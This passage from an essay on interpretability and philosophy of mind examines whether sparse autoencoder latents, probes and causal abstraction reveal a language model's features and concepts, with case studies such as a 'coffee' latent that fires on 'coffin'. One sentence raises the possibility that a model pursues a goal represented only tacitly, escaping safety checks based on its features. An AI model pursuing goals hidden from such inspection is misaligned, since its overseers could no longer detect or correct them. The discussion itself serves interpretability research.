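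Chanin and colleagues found such a case in Gemma-2-2B, a small language model. A latent that otherwise tracked words beginning with S fairly well was inactive on "short", where a latent for that word was active instead. When they removed the "short" latent, the correct first letter's lead over the others fell by more than 6 points on the model's output scale. Removing any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. Someone who had named the first latent "starts with S" after its strongest examples would have missed the exception. Shi and colleagues point out that this intervention establishes absorption for one latent in one dictionary. A wider test found average absorption rates of up to about 35%, but it covered only first-letter spelling and used thresholds the researchers had set by hand.

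### Are there canonical units?

Some researchers had hoped that a large enough dictionary would contain the network's real features. Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that its members don't break down into smaller units. They trained eight sparse autoencoders, with 768 to 98,304 latents each, on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, an older language model.

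Inserting latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one tests whether the smaller one is complete. If an inserted latent repeats information that the smaller dictionary already has, the reconstruction counts that information twice and gets worse. If the latent adds something new, the reconstruction improves. A dictionary with 1,536 latents had 657 that weren't similar to any in a dictionary with 768. Adding those 657 to the smaller dictionary reduced its reconstruction error by almost 10%. One of them was active on "make sure".

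Researchers tested whether latents are atomic by training a second autoencoder, called a meta-SAE, on the dictionary vectors of the first instead of on activations. It rewrote each of the 49,152 vectors as a sum of about four out of 2,304 "meta-latents". For example, it split the vector for Albert Einstein into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E, among others. Given descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, another language model picked the correct latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

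This is good evidence that a latent in a large dictionary need not be a smallest unit. It's weaker evidence about what the smallest units are, since the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the vectors and is itself trained to favor sparse descriptions. The test also didn't show that GPT-2 assembles "Einstein" from these parts. Leask and colleagues say they are uncertain whether canonical units exist, and recommend trying several dictionary sizes and using the one that suits the task.

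### Training the same autoencoder twice

Dictionaries can differ even when only the random seed, which sets an autoencoder's starting weights, has changed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders with about 33,000 latents each on one layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. Both received the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

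They then paired the latents of one autoencoder with those of the other, using an algorithm that makes the pairs as similar as possible overall. Each latent has a vector for reading the activation as well as its dictionary vector, and a pair counted as shared if both kinds of vector gave the same match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Only 42% of latents were shared. In a larger experiment on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents, 30% were shared. Even with nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in any one had no match in the other eight.

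Many of the unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One, for example, was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description predicted its activity well, but its counterpart in the other run had a similarity of just 0.10. So someone who trains one autoencoder and finds no latent for a property can't conclude that the property is missing from the activations.

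Other experiments found much more agreement. Leask and colleagues found matches for 94% of latents between two GPT-2 dictionaries with 3,072 latents each, and *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) also reports that its training runs were robust to the seed. These results don't necessarily conflict with the lower figures, because agreement depends on the size and type of dictionary. Paulo and Belrose found that agreement falls as dictionaries grow. They also found that it is higher with older autoencoders, which have a sparsity penalty like the one above, than with TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of the largest coefficients.

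The matching rule is also fairly loose, since a cosine of 0.7 allows an angle of about 45°. In the toy model, "blue" is (1, 0) and "blegg" is (0.71, 0.71), so their similarity is 0.71 and they would count as a match. All four properties can be paired with the four objects in this way, so the two dictionaries would count as identical.

### Readable features in random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether a readable description of a latent is a sign that it corresponds to something the network has learned. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the weights with random numbers, in some versions keeping the trained input embeddings. They then trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of both the trained and the randomised models.

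Another language model described a sample of latents from each autoencoder, then tried to use its descriptions to predict which words activated them. The scores for trained and randomised networks overlapped in the largest model, but the trained networks scored higher in the smaller models. Scores were close to chance in a control version that gave each occurrence of a word a new random embedding, so that the network couldn't process a word consistently.

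Latents in a random network can be readable because the same word enters the network as the same list of numbers each time, and random weights preserve much of this regularity. A latent that is active only on "the" has a simple and accurate description even in such a network. Latents from the randomised models tended to be active on one or a few words, while those from trained models covered a wider range of words in later layers. Heap and colleagues accept that autoencoders may recover learned features from trained models, but they show that a good average score for the descriptions doesn't establish this, because some of the readable structure comes from the text.

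### Do the best features keep coming back?

A realist about features holds that networks have certain features whether or not our methods find them. On this view, an unstable latent may be a failure of the autoencoder, so it doesn't show that the network lacks definite features. A realist would trust the latents that recur.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. Each had 16,384 latents, and they differed only in their starting weights. About 52% of latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Removing the stable latents from the reconstruction damaged it and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. On a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable latents collapsed,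 so stability could be used to tell a trained network from a random one, which readability could not.

Together, the unstable latents covered much the same region of activation space in every run, so they weren't just noise, but each run divided the region differently. The researchers reproduced this with artificial data in which 80 features pointed in independent directions and 20 lay in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but a latent from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. For such a group, we can say the network uses the plane, but no set of axes within it stands out.

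This is a strong reply to the claim that seed dependence shows latents are arbitrary. It doesn't show that the stable latents are the network's own units, because all 96 autoencoders had the same training objective. In the toy model, a sparsity penalty would favour objects over properties whatever the seed, so the objects could recur every time. Stability also varies with the method. Gerasimov and colleagues found that 81% of latents were stable and 0.3% unstable with the older kind of autoencoder, but this kind explained 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for the TopK kind at similar sparsity. It would be odd to conclude from the higher stability that GPT-2 has more real features, since the older kind describes its activations less accurately.

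Researchers have also matched latents between language models with different architectures, which extends the reply beyond a single network. However, models trained on similar text could share latents because of regularities in that text, and the autoencoders again share an objective.

### Descriptions and interventions

Realists can also argue that some descriptions better predict what a network will do when we change something. Suppose the twenty pictures had included no red cubes. A dictionary of the three remaining objects and a dictionary of properties would both fit the pictures perfectly, but the sparsity penalty would favour the dictionary of objects. If we then show the network a red cube and it produces (−1, −1), the dictionary of properties describes this exactly as red + cube. No sum of the three objects with non-negative coefficients is closer to (−1, −1) than an empty description.

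Tests on real models can distinguish between descriptions in a similar way. Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders with their dictionary vectors frozen at random values scored 0.87 for readable descriptions, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and did as well on one test of editing the model's output. But when researchers had to control a known mechanism by editing a few latents, a frozen dictionary did markedly worse. In another comparison, a standard autoencoder used 593 latents for a direction that had no effect on the model's output after the first position in a text, while an autoencoder trained to preserve the output used two. An analyst who wants to know what the network uses has good reason to prefer the second autoencoder's dictionary.

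In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) develop the realist position more generally. They argue that a trained network contains an explanation of its own behaviour, which researchers can try to extract. They call an explanation faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations at each layer. This excludes a table that goes straight from pictures to answers, even if its answers match the network's, because it has no intermediate steps.

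But it doesn't settle whether the vision model has two features or four, since both descriptions reproduce its activations at this layer exactly. Interventions may not settle it either. If we erase the shape by setting the second number to zero, a blegg produces (1, 0). This is blue with no shape in the property description, and equal parts blegg and blube in the object description. Both predict a tie between "blegg" and "blube". Ayonrinde and Jaburi also connect understanding with compression, which would favour the two properties more strongly as the number of colours and shapes grows. That is a reason to prefer the shorter description, but the longer one is still accurate.

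A further argument for realism is that the world has regularities, training data inherits them, and networks generalise by learning them. If there are natural categories, such as species or chemical elements, a good description of any network that predicts well may have to mention them. This could explain why separately trained networks have similar features. However, the existence of natural categories doesn't settle whether to describe a network in terms of dogs or separate breeds. It also doesn't show that a given network uses a category, since Heap and colleagues found traces of the text's structure in networks that had learned nothing.

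### A harmless claim and a stronger one

A realist can accept that we should choose a description to suit our purpose. Someone checking the vision model's answers can list the four objects, while someone asking how it will handle a new combination can use colour and shape. Paulo and Belrose similarly regard the latents of sparse autoencoders as a useful way of dividing up activation space, not as a complete list of what the model truly uses.

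The stronger claim is that there is no fact about which features a network has. The experiments on dictionary size and random seeds don't establish this, because they varied the autoencoder, not the network. But the realist replies don't show that there is always one correct list of features.

The stronger claim is plausible for some choices, such as which axes to use for a plane that every autoencoder divides differently, or whether the vision model has two features or four. It is much less plausible for everything we might say about a network. Both good descriptions of the vision model imply that this layer carries colour, and that erasing the second number makes bleggs and blubes indistinguishable to the next layer. A description that implied otherwise would be wrong. If the network also had an output for whether the object is blue, computed by a neuron that depends only on the first number,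 it would use colour on its own, and a description in terms of the four objects would have to recover colour by adding the blegg and blube features.

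## The view that content comes from information and use

If a neuron computes whether an object is blue from a single number in the layer below, that number carries information about colour, and a later part of the network uses the information. Many philosophers of cognitive science think that an internal state that meets these two conditions has most of what it needs to be a representation. Many would add that the state must be able to be wrong. A number that represents blue, for example, could take its "blue" value when the object is red, and the network would then treat the object as blue.

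On this view, a network has a concept of French if it has an internal state that carries information about whether a text is French, and if this information affects the output. This state doesn't have to be a direction.

### Three criteria and their tests

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turned the view into a set of tests for language models. She splits a network at one layer, so that the layers below encode the input as an activation and the layers above decode it into an output. She then asks whether the activations represent some property of the inputs in a given task, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. She proposes three criteria:

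- Information: the activations carry information about the property.
- Use: the network uses this information to perform the task.
- Misrepresentation: an activation could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property for some input.

A successful probe is enough for the first criterion. The information is the amount by which learning the activation reduces one's uncertainty about the property, and a probe gives a lower limit on it:

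information ≥ uncertainty without the activation − average loss of the probe

If half of the subjects are plural, the uncertainty about a subject's grammatical number is 1 bit. A probe with an average loss of 0.2 bits on new sentences therefore shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information about number.

To test for use, a researcher makes the activation less informative about the property, without changing its information about anything else, and checks whether the output gets worse in a way that fits the property. For example, after "the man with the children", a model might give "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If the intervention changes this to 50% each, the model was using information about number. If the model instead gives "was" 99% and "were" 1%, its predictions may be worse, but it still prefers the singular, so the intervention probably damaged something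 other than the information about number.

To test for misrepresentation, researchers correct an activation instead of erasing part of it. Suppose that BERT, an older language model, wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it represented "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher can change the activation until probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, again leaving other properties alone. If BERT then gives a higher probability to "grammatical", the original activation misrepresented the word. If no probe could read parts of speech from that layer, the layer wouldn't misrepresent "waltzes", because it wouldn't represent parts of speech.

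Both interventions depend on a choice of probes. Nobody can tell from the weights how the later layers extract information from an activation, so Harding uses probes as stand-ins for those layers. An intervention counts as erasing the information only if it makes the predictions of every plausible probe less certain. She suggests that plausible probes are linear and no bigger than they need to be, but doesn't fully settle what makes a probe plausible.

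It is also hard to erase one property without changing others, since no one has a list of the others. One common method trains a linear probe, removes the directions the probe uses, and repeats this until linear probes fail. Harding points out that this can disturb other properties that share the same directions. A non-linear probe may also still recover the property the researcher meant to erase.

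*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) treats the third criterion as redundant for its own purposes. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that a test of whether something is a representation need not mention error, because representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. I think this is right about the general criterion. A state that carries imperfect information and affects the output will sometimes affect it wrongly, so a state that meets the first two criteria will nearly always meet the third. But the test for error is still useful for single inputs, where it can distinguish a model that misrepresented "waltzes" as a verb from one that failed for some other reason.

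### What gives a state its content

Harding's tests start from a property the researcher has chosen. They don't explain why a state represents that property rather than another that usually occurs with it, which a theory of content must do.

Such a theory also has to identify the vehicles, the things that have the content. In *Content and Its Vehicles in Connectionist Systems* (2007), the philosopher Nicholas Shea proposed that the vehicles in some networks are clusters of activations. Williams and colleagues count this paper among the work that anticipated the current debate about directions. Suppose a network learns to sort pictures of animals, and all the dog pictures produce activations in one region of a layer's activation space. The activation for a new dog picture matches none of the old ones exactly, but it falls in the same region, and the later layers treat it the same way. To explain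 why the network gets the new picture right, we need to give content to the region rather than to any exact activation. In the vision model with blue eggs and red cubes, this would give four vehicles, one for each kind of object, even though two directions are enough to tell them apart.

Informational theories identify a state's content with what the state indicates, as smoke indicates fire. Under Fred Dretske's strict definition, a state carries the information that something is true only if its truth is certain given the state and particular background conditions. Others require only that the state make it more probable. A latent's content would then be whatever its activity makes certain or more probable. Researchers who name a latent after the text that activates it are in effect applying an informational theory.

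According to structural theories, representations are like maps. A dot on a map stands for a town partly because its distances from other dots match the town's distances from other towns. A single latent would therefore have content only as part of a system. The circle of weekdays from the section on directions is a good candidate for this kind of content, since its order matches the order of the days. But the same circle would fit the seven notes of a musical scale equally well, and the order would still match if we moved every label one place around the circle. Something besides structure must therefore help determine which point stands for Monday.

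Teleosemantic theories hold that a state's content depends on its function, and that its function depends on a history of selection. Karen Neander's example is a state in a toad's visual system that occurs in response to small, dark, moving things. Toads with this state caught more flies, so evolution preserved it, and on her account it represents small, dark, moving things. In a neural network, training takes the place of evolution. A state represents French if training kept the weights that produce it because they helped the network track French. The theory is hard to apply to latents, because a latent belongs to a sparse autoencoder and was never selected by the language model's training, so the theory has to apply to the direction that the latent picks out. It also has to account for pretraining and fine-tuning selecting for different things.

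### Do language models meet these conditions?

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that language models meet key conditions from several theories. Their main example is the network trained on Othello moves. In the original study of this network, probes identified the contents of each square with an error rate of 1.7%. A powerful enough probe might have achieved this by extracting the list of moves from the activations and computing the board from them, so Goldstein and Levinstein also cite the study's interventions. When the researchers edited the activations to encode a different board, the network predicted moves that fitted the new board, even when no legal game could have produced it.

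For structure, they cite an experiment with GPT-3, an older language model that had only processed text. After a few examples that paired shades of red with numerical colour codes, it could name shades of blue from their codes. For selection, they argue that training is similar enough to evolution because both produce a standard for what counts as working properly, even though training adjusts weights directly towards lower error instead of depending on random mutations.

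The case for the Othello network is strong, but the case for language models in general is weaker because the evidence for the different conditions comes from different systems. A sceptic could accept every finding and still doubt that any one state in any one model meets all the conditions. The colour experiment also tested GPT-3's answers, not its activations, although Goldstein and Levinstein cite other work that found a similar structure in text-only models' vectors for colour words.

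They also reply to the objection that a text-only model can't represent cats because it has never had contact with them. Cats are among the causes of texts about cats, so a long causal chain connects cats to the model. A state can also carry information about something that didn't cause it. A falling barometer indicates a storm because a drop in air pressure causes both. I think this is a good answer to the objection, but it leaves open whether a given state represents cats, talk about cats or the word "cat".

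### Coffee and coffins

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, describe a latent for which this matters. They studied Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model with 32 layers, using existing sparse autoencoders with about 32,000 latents per layer. Another language model had already labelled the latents.

One latent in layer 18, labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms", behaved much as its label suggests. It was active on "coffee" and "espresso", and on German and Japanese translations of the same passage. Strengthening it made the model complete "My favorite drink is" with "coffee" instead of "a margarita".

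A latent in layer 29 had the label "references to coffee" but was also active on "coffin". When the researchers gave the model a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral, it normally continued with "coffin". When they suppressed the latent, the model used words such as "casket" instead. They concluded that the latent refers to the token "coff" and not to coffee. A similar latent had a label about Morocco but was active on "morsel" and "morals".

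Philosophers call this kind of puzzle the disjunction problem. We could say that the latent represents coffee and is wrong about coffins, or that it represents coffee-or-coffins and is right both times. If we can always widen the content to cover whatever activates a state, no state is ever wrong. The researchers' own answer, "coff", also makes the latent right both times, but it names one thing that the two words share.

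A simple informational theory can't rule out any of the three. Suppose that a million words of text contain "coffee" 950 times and "coffin" 50 times, and that the latent is active on exactly these 1,000 words:

| Possible content | Probability for any word | Probability when the latent is active | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| coffee | 0.095% | 95% | 1,000 times |
| coffin | 0.005% | 5% | 1,000 times |
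| "coff" | 0.1% | 100% | 1,000 times |

The latent's activity makes "coffee", "coff" and "coffee or coffin" each 1,000 times more probable. Dretske's stricter definition requires certainty, so it excludes "coffee", because there is still a 5% chance of "coffin" when the latent is active. But it allows both "coff" and "coffee or coffin", since both are certain.

Dretske tried to explain how a state can be wrong by tying its content to what it indicates during a learning period. A state that indicated only coffee while the network was learning could later misrepresent a coffin as coffee. This doesn't help much here, because Llama's training text presumably mentioned coffins many times.

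Jerry Fodor proposed a different solution. A mule painted to look like a zebra can make someone think of a zebra, but only because zebras make people think of zebras. Zebras would still do this even if painted mules didn't, so the thought is about zebras. For the latent to represent coffee, its response to coffins would have to depend on its response to coffee in this one-sided way. If it responds to both words because of their spelling, neither response depends on the other, and Fodor's theory also supports "coff" as the content.

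The teleosemantic answer depends on why training produced the latent's direction. If the direction lowered the model's error on both words, its function is to track something wider than coffee. If it helped only with texts about coffee, and the response to coffins was a harmless side effect, theorists could disagree, as they do about the toad. Neander looks at what the state responds to, which here would be "coff". Ruth Millikan looks at what the rest of the system does with the state. On her view, if the later layers used it only to write about coffee, it would represent coffee, and its response to coffins would be an error. A structural theorist would instead ask whether the latent is related to other latents as coffee is to tea and espresso, or as "coff" is to other strings of letters.

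These answers make different predictions, so we can test some of them. Harding suggests testing on inputs where correlated properties come apart. In our case these are words for coffee without "coff" in them, and words for coffins without it:

| If the content is | "coffee" | "espresso" | "coffin" | "casket" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| coffee | active | active | active by mistake | inactive |
| coffee or coffins | active | active | active | active |
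| "coff" | active | inactive | active | inactive |

"Espresso" is the most useful word here, but Ronge and colleagues describe the latent's response to such words inconsistently. In one place they say it is active on "coff" as well as on coffee and related terms, and in another they say it is active on "coff" but not on coffee and related terms.

The funeral sentence is more informative. With the latent suppressed, the model went on writing about the same object under another name. If the latent represented coffins, suppressing it should have steered the model away from them altogether, so "coff" fits much better than "coffee or coffins" as a label for the latent.

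The experiment is weaker evidence about what the latent normally does. The researchers added −20 times the latent's activity to its original activity, so an activity of 1 became −19, whereas switching the latent off would have made it 0. Harding warns that pushing activations far outside their usual range can produce strange behaviour for reasons unrelated to their content. The intervention also changes nothing where the latent's activity is 0, so the latent must have been active somewhere before the word "coffin" appeared. It might track the word that the model is about to write, which would make sense so close to the output. It might also be active on the marker that opens every text, as the coffee latent in layer 18 is.

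A better experiment would set the latent to zero in sentences that already contain "coffin" and measure how well the model predicts the following words. If the predictions improve, the latent's activity was interfering with the later layers, and one could argue that it represents coffee and was active in error. If they get worse, the activity on "coffin" was useful, and the latent's content must be wide enough to include "coffin".

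I think "coff" is the most likely answer for this latent. In that case the mistake was in the label, not the latent. According to Joshi and colleagues, an automatic label supports only the claim that the description predicts when the latent is active. In the imaginary million words, "coffee" would predict this correctly 95% of the time.

Harding accepts that it may be indeterminate which of two properties a network represents if they are so closely correlated in the training data that no intervention can change the information about one without changing the information about the other.

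### Causal abstraction

Suppressing a latent and getting "casket" shows that the latent has some effect. To show that a network uses a state in a particular way, researchers need to predict what should happen when the state changes. Causal abstraction is a formal framework for deriving such predictions from an algorithm.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*, and we think it starts by adding the first two. The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, S = *a* + *b*, and its output is S + *c*. We can test this with a swap, which *Parasite Features* (2026) calls a source-to-base intervention:

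1. Run the network on a base input, such as 1, 2, 3. The output is 6.
2. Run it on a source input, such as 4, 5, 7. Here S is 9.
3. Run the base input again, but replace the part of the activation that is supposed to hold S with the same part from the source run.

The algorithm predicts an output of 9 + 3 = 12. If the part we copied instead held the sum of the last two numbers, its value from the source run would be 12, and the output would be 1 + 12 = 13. Researchers repeat this for many pairs of inputs and count how often the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction. If it nearly always matches, they conclude that the network has an internal counterpart of S and uses it as the algorithm does.

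This is a much stricter test of use than checking whether the output changes, but it isn't good at finding errors. As Harding points out, the swap method relies on the network having represented the source input correctly. If it didn't, the swap copies the mistake.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) emphasises that the network and the algorithm can also agree under interventions without this showing which part of the network holds S. Identifying that part requires an alignment, which assigns a separate part of the network to each variable. In the simplest version, each variable gets its own set of neurons. But networks often spread information over many neurons, so researchers usually first apply a function called an alignment map, which converts the activation into a new list of numbers with S in some of the entries. They swap those entries, then apply the inverse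 function to turn the list back into an activation.

### Why the maps need limits

Most researchers use linear alignment maps, such as rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the maps to be linear. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if any reversible map is allowed, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for the task, under fairly weak assumptions. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations and that the later layers can produce every possible output.

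The rough reason is that if every input produces a distinct activation, a powerful enough map can identify the input from its activation, calculate S and write the result into one entry. After the swap, the inverse map has to produce an activation that makes the later layers output 12. Such an activation exists because the later layers can produce every output. The swap then succeeds whether or not the network ever computed S, because the map and its inverse do the computation.

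Sutter and colleagues also tested this. In one task, the model has to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". With non-linear maps, the swaps matched the algorithm's predictions 100% of the time in untrained language models with random weights. In a simpler task, a small network compares two pairs of objects. Earlier work with linear maps had found that the first layer matched the algorithm best, but with more powerful maps the difference between layers disappeared.

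The obvious reply is to restrict the maps to linear ones, which avoid the problem and suit the dot products that neurons compute. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) treats this restriction as part of the wider question of which operations on a network should count as evidence that it implements an algorithm. It also notes that nobody had found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model, although some variables need several dimensions.

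But this describes only what researchers have found so far, mostly with linear tools. The small networks that encode positions in onion-like layers show that non-linear representations are possible, and a search limited to linear maps could miss them. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because linear maps may leave out information that the network uses, but if we allow non-linear maps, we have no principled way to trade complexity against accuracy.

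I think the dilemma is real but less damaging than it sounds. Probes have the same problem, since a powerful enough probe can learn the task itself. Researchers deal with this by checking whether the same kind of probe can also learn random labels. An untrained network could serve as a similar check on alignment maps. If maps of a given complexity match the algorithm equally well in trained and untrained networks, the match is no evidence that training produced a counterpart of S. If they do much better in the trained network, it has something the untrained one lacks. Sutter and colleagues found such a difference in the Pythia models, where simpler maps were enough for a perfect match as training went on.

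## The view that a concept is an ability of the whole system

We find out whether a child has the concept of a dog by watching what she does. She might call both poodles and Labradors dogs, use a different word for cats, and expect a dog to bark. On the fourth view, having the concept is being able to do such things. The ability belongs to the child, not to any part of her brain. Similarly, a car can reverse because of its gearbox, but it is the car that reverses. A network's ability to process French may depend heavily on layer 12, but that layer can't translate a sentence by itself.

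The view has roots in the work of Ludwig Wittgenstein and Gilbert Ryle, who explained the meaning of a word by its use. Its defenders have to say which abilities are enough for having a concept. Sorting things correctly doesn't seem to be enough, since a smoke alarm distinguishes smoky air from clear air and few people would say it has a concept of smoke.

### Recombining thoughts

Gareth Evans proposed a stricter requirement, the Generality Constraint, in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). Someone who can think "a is F" and "b is G" must also be able to think "a is G" and "b is F". For example, if you can think that Fido is hungry and that Tom is asleep, you can also think that Fido is asleep. Thinking that Fido is hungry therefore uses two abilities, one for thinking about Fido and one for thinking of something as hungry, and you can use each without the other. The smoke alarm has only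 one response, which doesn't divide into separate abilities. Evans preferred to explain the structure of thoughts by the abilities a thinker uses, so his constraint doesn't require any item in the head that stands for Fido.

Philosophers disagree about how strong the constraint should be. *The generality of particular thought* objects to two arguments for a strong version and defends a weaker one. In *Varieties of the generality constraint* (2011), Clapp and Duhau warned that arguments go wrong when they appeal to the constraint without specifying which version they mean. If a model can reason about rusty keys and about even numbers, for example, the strongest version would also require it to make sense of a rusty number, while a weaker version would let us leave such combinations out of the test.

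Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn used a closely related observation against neural networks in 1988. Anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". They called this systematicity and treated it as a fact that a theory of the mind must explain. Russin, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *From Frege to ChatGPT*, present Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument as a dilemma. If the mind works with symbols, the explanation is simple, because both sentences use the same three symbols and the same rule for combining them. A network has no such parts, so it could learn to understand one sentence without the other. Either networks fail to match people, or they match people by implementing a symbol system and so offer no new theory of the mind.

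David Chalmers replied that the argument that neural networks aren't systematic would apply even to a network that implements a symbol system, because it relies on features that this network would also have. Everyone agrees that such a network is possible. Robert Hadley pointed out that someone could program a symbol system to be unsystematic, so symbols don't guarantee systematicity either.

Researchers have since tested networks on artificial languages, where they control exactly what the training data contains. According to Millière and Buckner, standard transformers were nearly perfect at using known words in new combinations within familiar structures, which is roughly what Evans's constraint requires. They failed almost completely at producing structures absent from training, such as deeper nesting of phrases like "the cup on the table in the kitchen". Researchers later traced part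 of this failure to quirks of the test, and when they removed those quirks, the models did much better.

### Fodor's symbols

Fodor thought that the ability view gets the order of explanation backwards. He held that a concept is a particular mental symbol, like a word in an inner language. Someone has the concept of a dog if they have a symbol with the right causal connection to dogs. Having that symbol usually enables them to sort dogs and reason about them, but the concept doesn't consist in these abilities.

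One of Fodor's arguments is that abilities to recognise things don't combine as concepts do. Anyone who has the concepts of a pet and of a fish can combine them into the concept of a pet fish. But someone might be good at recognising typical pets, such as dogs, and typical fish, such as trout, and still be bad at recognising pet fish. Fodor concluded that concepts can't be abilities of this kind. Ryle had accepted a similar conflict and drawn the opposite conclusion. As Russin and colleagues explain, he held that the use of a word varies too much with context for the word to make the same contribution to every sentence.

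The pet fish argument works against the claim that concepts are abilities to recognise things, but not against Evans's view that they are abilities to think of something as a pet or as a fish. Those abilities have to combine to meet Evans's constraint. Fodor could still ask what explains the combining, and his answer would again be symbols.

Fodor's view makes it important to find items inside a neural network that recur in different combinations. One candidate is the vector for "cats" in McCoy and colleagues' tensor products, which is the same whether the cats chase or flee. *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (2022) turned Fodor's criteria for concepts into tests for networks. The ability view doesn't require recurring items, although they might explain how a network comes to have the ability.

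### A chess program and its queen

In a review of Fodor's book on the language of thought, Daniel Dennett described a conversation in which the designer of a chess program complained that a rival program thought it should get its queen out early. The description was useful for predicting how the rival program would play. But nothing like "get the queen out early" was written anywhere in that program. The habit resulted from many other instructions working together.

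Suppose a chess program scores positions higher when its pieces can reach more squares. After each player has moved the king's pawn forward two squares, White's queen can reach 4 squares. From g4, it could reach 14. No other piece gains as many squares from a single move, so the program will tend to bring out its queen, though its code contains no rule about when to do so.

Dennett called this tacit representation. A system represents something explicitly if it contains an item that stands for it, such as a line of code or a cell in a spreadsheet. It represents something tacitly if it behaves in the right ways without relying on a stored rule or statement to do so. Dennett also argued that some knowledge has to be tacit. A chess player might look up a stored rule about how knights move, but would still have to apply it. If applying a rule always required another stored rule, the process would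 never end.

Smith uses Dennett's distinction against the strong feature hypothesis, which holds that nearly every feature a network uses is a direction. Language models can state many facts for which nobody has found a latent. Some researchers take this as a sign that many more features remain to be found, but that follows only if a model needs an explicit representation of each fact it can state. The plan to make a model safe by checking all its features could fail for the same reason, since the model might pursue a goal that it represents only tacitly. Smith compares this to animals, which behave in ways that spread their genes without representing that aim.

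His clearest example is AlphaZero, a program that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. It may prefer one move because that move did better across a very long search. The preference is explicit at the end of the search, but the reasons for it may not be explicitly represented anywhere.

These examples show that tacit knowledge is possible, but not how much of a language model's knowledge is tacit. Smith would be surprised to find a search like AlphaZero's inside a language model. The network trained on Othello moves is better evidence. Its activations encode the contents of each square, but Millière and Buckner report that it seems to compute them with many local rules of thumb, some of which conflict. If so, it represents the board explicitly but has only tacit knowledge of how moves change it.

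### Henry's car keys

In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued for the more radical conclusion that people don't have beliefs at all if human memory works like a certain kind of neural network. In that case, they claimed, beliefs would be like phlogiston, a substance that chemists once used to explain burning but that doesn't exist. They took no position on whether human memory does work this way.

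Their argument starts from how people ordinarily think about beliefs. In their example, Henry wakes from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. This makes sense to us, so we must think that a person can lose beliefs one at a time.

We also assume that beliefs have separate effects. A butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs. When he concludes that the butler is lying, we assume there is a fact about whether he inferred this from his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both. Ramsey and colleagues call the idea that beliefs are separate items with contents, each of which can be active on one occasion and idle on another, "propositional modularity".

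They then trained a small network to judge whether 16 statements, such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have legs", were true. The network had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit, with 73 weights and biases that together stored all the answers. Each answer depended on many of these weights and biases, and each of them affected many answers, so no part of the network was obviously its belief that dogs have fur. The researchers trained a second network on the same statements plus "Fish have eggs". It differed from the first in many places, and they found nothing in the differences that corresponded to the added belief.

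The first network also gave the right answers for "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", neither of which was in its training data. On the ability view, this looks like a modest form of what Evans required. But the input format helped, because the first eight digits always stood for the animal and the last eight for the attribute.

A defender of the ability view might say that the network's belief that dogs have fur is just its disposition to respond correctly to that statement. Ramsey and colleagues considered a similar proposal, that beliefs are dispositions to produce particular activations. They accepted that dispositions last, as beliefs do, whereas an activation exists only while the network processes an input. But they couldn't see how to separate one disposition from another. In a network like theirs, it makes no sense to say that the disposition about the hotel helped produce a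 conclusion while the one about the train played no part.

### Do separable directions answer the argument?

Ramsey and colleagues admitted that their argument would be seriously undermined if someone discovered a hidden encoding that kept beliefs separate. They thought their critics had to show that such an encoding was likely. Researchers have since found many directions that they can read and change, which partly meets this demand.

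These findings show that information can involve many neurons and still be separable. In the toy example, the direction for French, (0.6, 0.8, 0), uses the same two neurons as (−0.8, 0.6, 0), a direction at right angles to it. Removing the component along either direction leaves the reading along the other unchanged. So a network may have separate items even though each neuron contributes to many things.

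The comparison of the two small networks is also weak evidence. If they started from different random weights, they would have differed in many places even without the extra statement. Finding out what the statement changed would require training more copies of the same network, or matching up the networks' internal states before comparing them. Ramsey and colleagues also claimed that all networks that store "dogs have fur" have nothing in common that a theory of networks could describe. The matches between latents of different language models are some evidence against this.

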